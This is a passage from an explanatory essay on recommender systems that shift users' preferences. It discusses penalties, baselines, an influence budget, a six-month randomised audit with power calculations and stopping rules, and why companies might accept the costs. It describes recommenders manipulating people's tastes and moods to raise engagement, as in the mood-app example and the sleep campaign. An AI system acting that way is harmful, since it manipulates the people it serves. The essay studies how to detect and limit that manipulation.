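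A real company couldn't observe people's preferences directly, so it would have to rely on the learned model. When the team trained its systems with that model, the penalised system still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A company that checked its recommender with such a model could badly underestimate how much the recommender was shifting people's preferences.

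Keeping the recommender short-sighted is only a partial remedy, and it gives up the possible benefits of planning ahead. Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out that a recommender that plans ahead could, for example, arrange lessons in a sensible order or serve someone's wellbeing over months.

### Choosing the baseline

The penalty's usefulness depends on its baselines. If Mara's original preferences were the only baseline, the penalty would push the system to keep her tastes exactly as they are, which Carroll and colleagues don't want either. A random recommender isn't a neutral baseline, because its choices depend on the catalogue. On a service full of pranks, it would mostly show pranks. If that raised Mara's natural valence for them to 0.4, an evening of pranks would score 1.0, again more than the dramas.

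*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of a good outcome for people whose preferences can change. Each either tends to allow unwanted influence or is too cautious. One cautious definition allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences considered. Doing nothing always meets this condition, so a system using the definition would probably often do nothing, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment*.

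Kanwal and Tran propose a budget for influence. At each step, designers would estimate the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and with a baseline. Each distance would have to stay within a cap, and their sum within the budget. With a daily cap of 0.1 and a budget of 2, the system could keep Mara 0.1 away from her baseline for 20 days, or 0.05 away for 40. A small but permanent change would therefore eventually use up the budget, even if she was happy with the change.

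They say the right baseline depends on the setting. In education, it might be what a student would come to want if taught by a human tutor. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch with no experiments, and someone would still have to choose the baseline, the cap and the budget.

### An audit plan

A company can measure one baseline directly by giving ordinary recommendations to a randomly chosen group of users. In an audit of Mara's app, all the participants would agree to take part and wear the headband. The app would record everyone's readings but use them to choose music for only half the participants, and the other half would be the control group.

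The audit should last at least six months, because people can take three months or more to adjust to a new algorithm. Everyone would then get ordinary recommendations for two more months, because the effects of the sleep campaign continued after it ended.

| Question | Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do people feel better later? | Mood ratings several hours after listening, and a monthly wellbeing questionnaire | Measured valence rises but the ratings don't |
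| Can the system's favourites be trusted? | Next-day ratings of the highest-scoring 1 percent of songs | People like them no more than other songs |
| Are tastes shifting? | Monthly ratings of the same 50 songs | Bigger changes than in the control group |
| Is the app causing relapses? | Number of drops into low mood | More drops than in the control group |
| Who leaves? | A short survey of people who quit | Unhappy people quit more often |

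The analysis should include people who quit, so the app can't improve its results by losing unhappy users. Partnership on AI suggests getting enough survey answers by paying a panel of users to respond regularly.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in wellbeing, the audit needs final survey answers from about 1,570 people in each group. In Stray and colleagues' six-month feed experiment, about 40 percent of participants completed the final survey. At that rate, the company would have to recruit about 3,900 people per group.

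Even an audit of that size could miss harm to a small minority. Suppose wellbeing would fall by half a standard deviation in 25 percent of people without the app, and the app raises that share to 27 percent. Detecting the increase would take about 7,500 final answers per group.

The stopping rule should be written down before the audit starts. For example, an independent monitor could compare the groups every month for six months and end the trial if wellbeing was lower in the valence group with p < 0.01. Six checks at that threshold carry at most a 6 percent chance of stopping a harmless app by mistake. The monitor could also immediately move any participant who became seriously distressed to ordinary recommendations.

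Passing the audit once wouldn't be enough, because companies change their software constantly. Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe numerical guardrails, which limit how much any later change may reduce a chosen measure. For this app, the delayed mood ratings would make a better guardrail than measured valence. Outside researchers would struggle to run the audit alone, because reliable evidence about a recommender's effects may require experiments on the platform itself.

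### Why a company would accept the cost

A 30 percent fall in engagement, even in a simulation, would worry any company that sells advertising, but the effect on revenue depends partly on how long customers stay. Suppose 5 percent of customers leave each month, so that the average customer stays for 20 months, and safeguards reduce listening by 10 percent. A fixed-price subscription service would gain if the safeguards also made customers even slightly less likely to leave, while a service whose advertising income depends on hours of listening would gain only if fewer than 4.5 percent left each month. Whether these safeguards would keep customers longer is unknown.

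The feed experiment by Stray and colleagues gives some evidence that changes for the public good need not reduce engagement much. On average, the five alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers conclude that some platforms could do more good without losing engagement. But time on a platform is an imperfect guide to revenue.

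Kuaishou and Meta already use survey answers in their rankings, which shows that large companies will add aims other than clicks, but not that they would accept a loss to do so. The sleep campaign is less encouraging because its failure increased use, and a company paid by advertisers would have little financial reason to correct it.

Letting people choose a mood is cheap and could help sell the app, so companies may well adopt it voluntarily. Penalties on shifting people's tastes and six-month audits are much less likely to appear without outside pressure, because a company that paid for them alone could be at a disadvantage to its rivals. A legal requirement would impose similar costs on all of them. The EU's upcoming requirements on risk management and stated accuracy may cover part of the audit, but they don't prescribe a control group or a limit on changing people's tastes.

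Public ownership might not solve the problem either. Partnership on AI notes that engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. It suggests letting outside organisations offer their own feeds on existing platforms. Mara could then choose a feed ranked by a group of doctors who earn nothing from her listening time. Someone would have to pay the doctors, and the app would have to share its catalogue, and perhaps her readings, with them.
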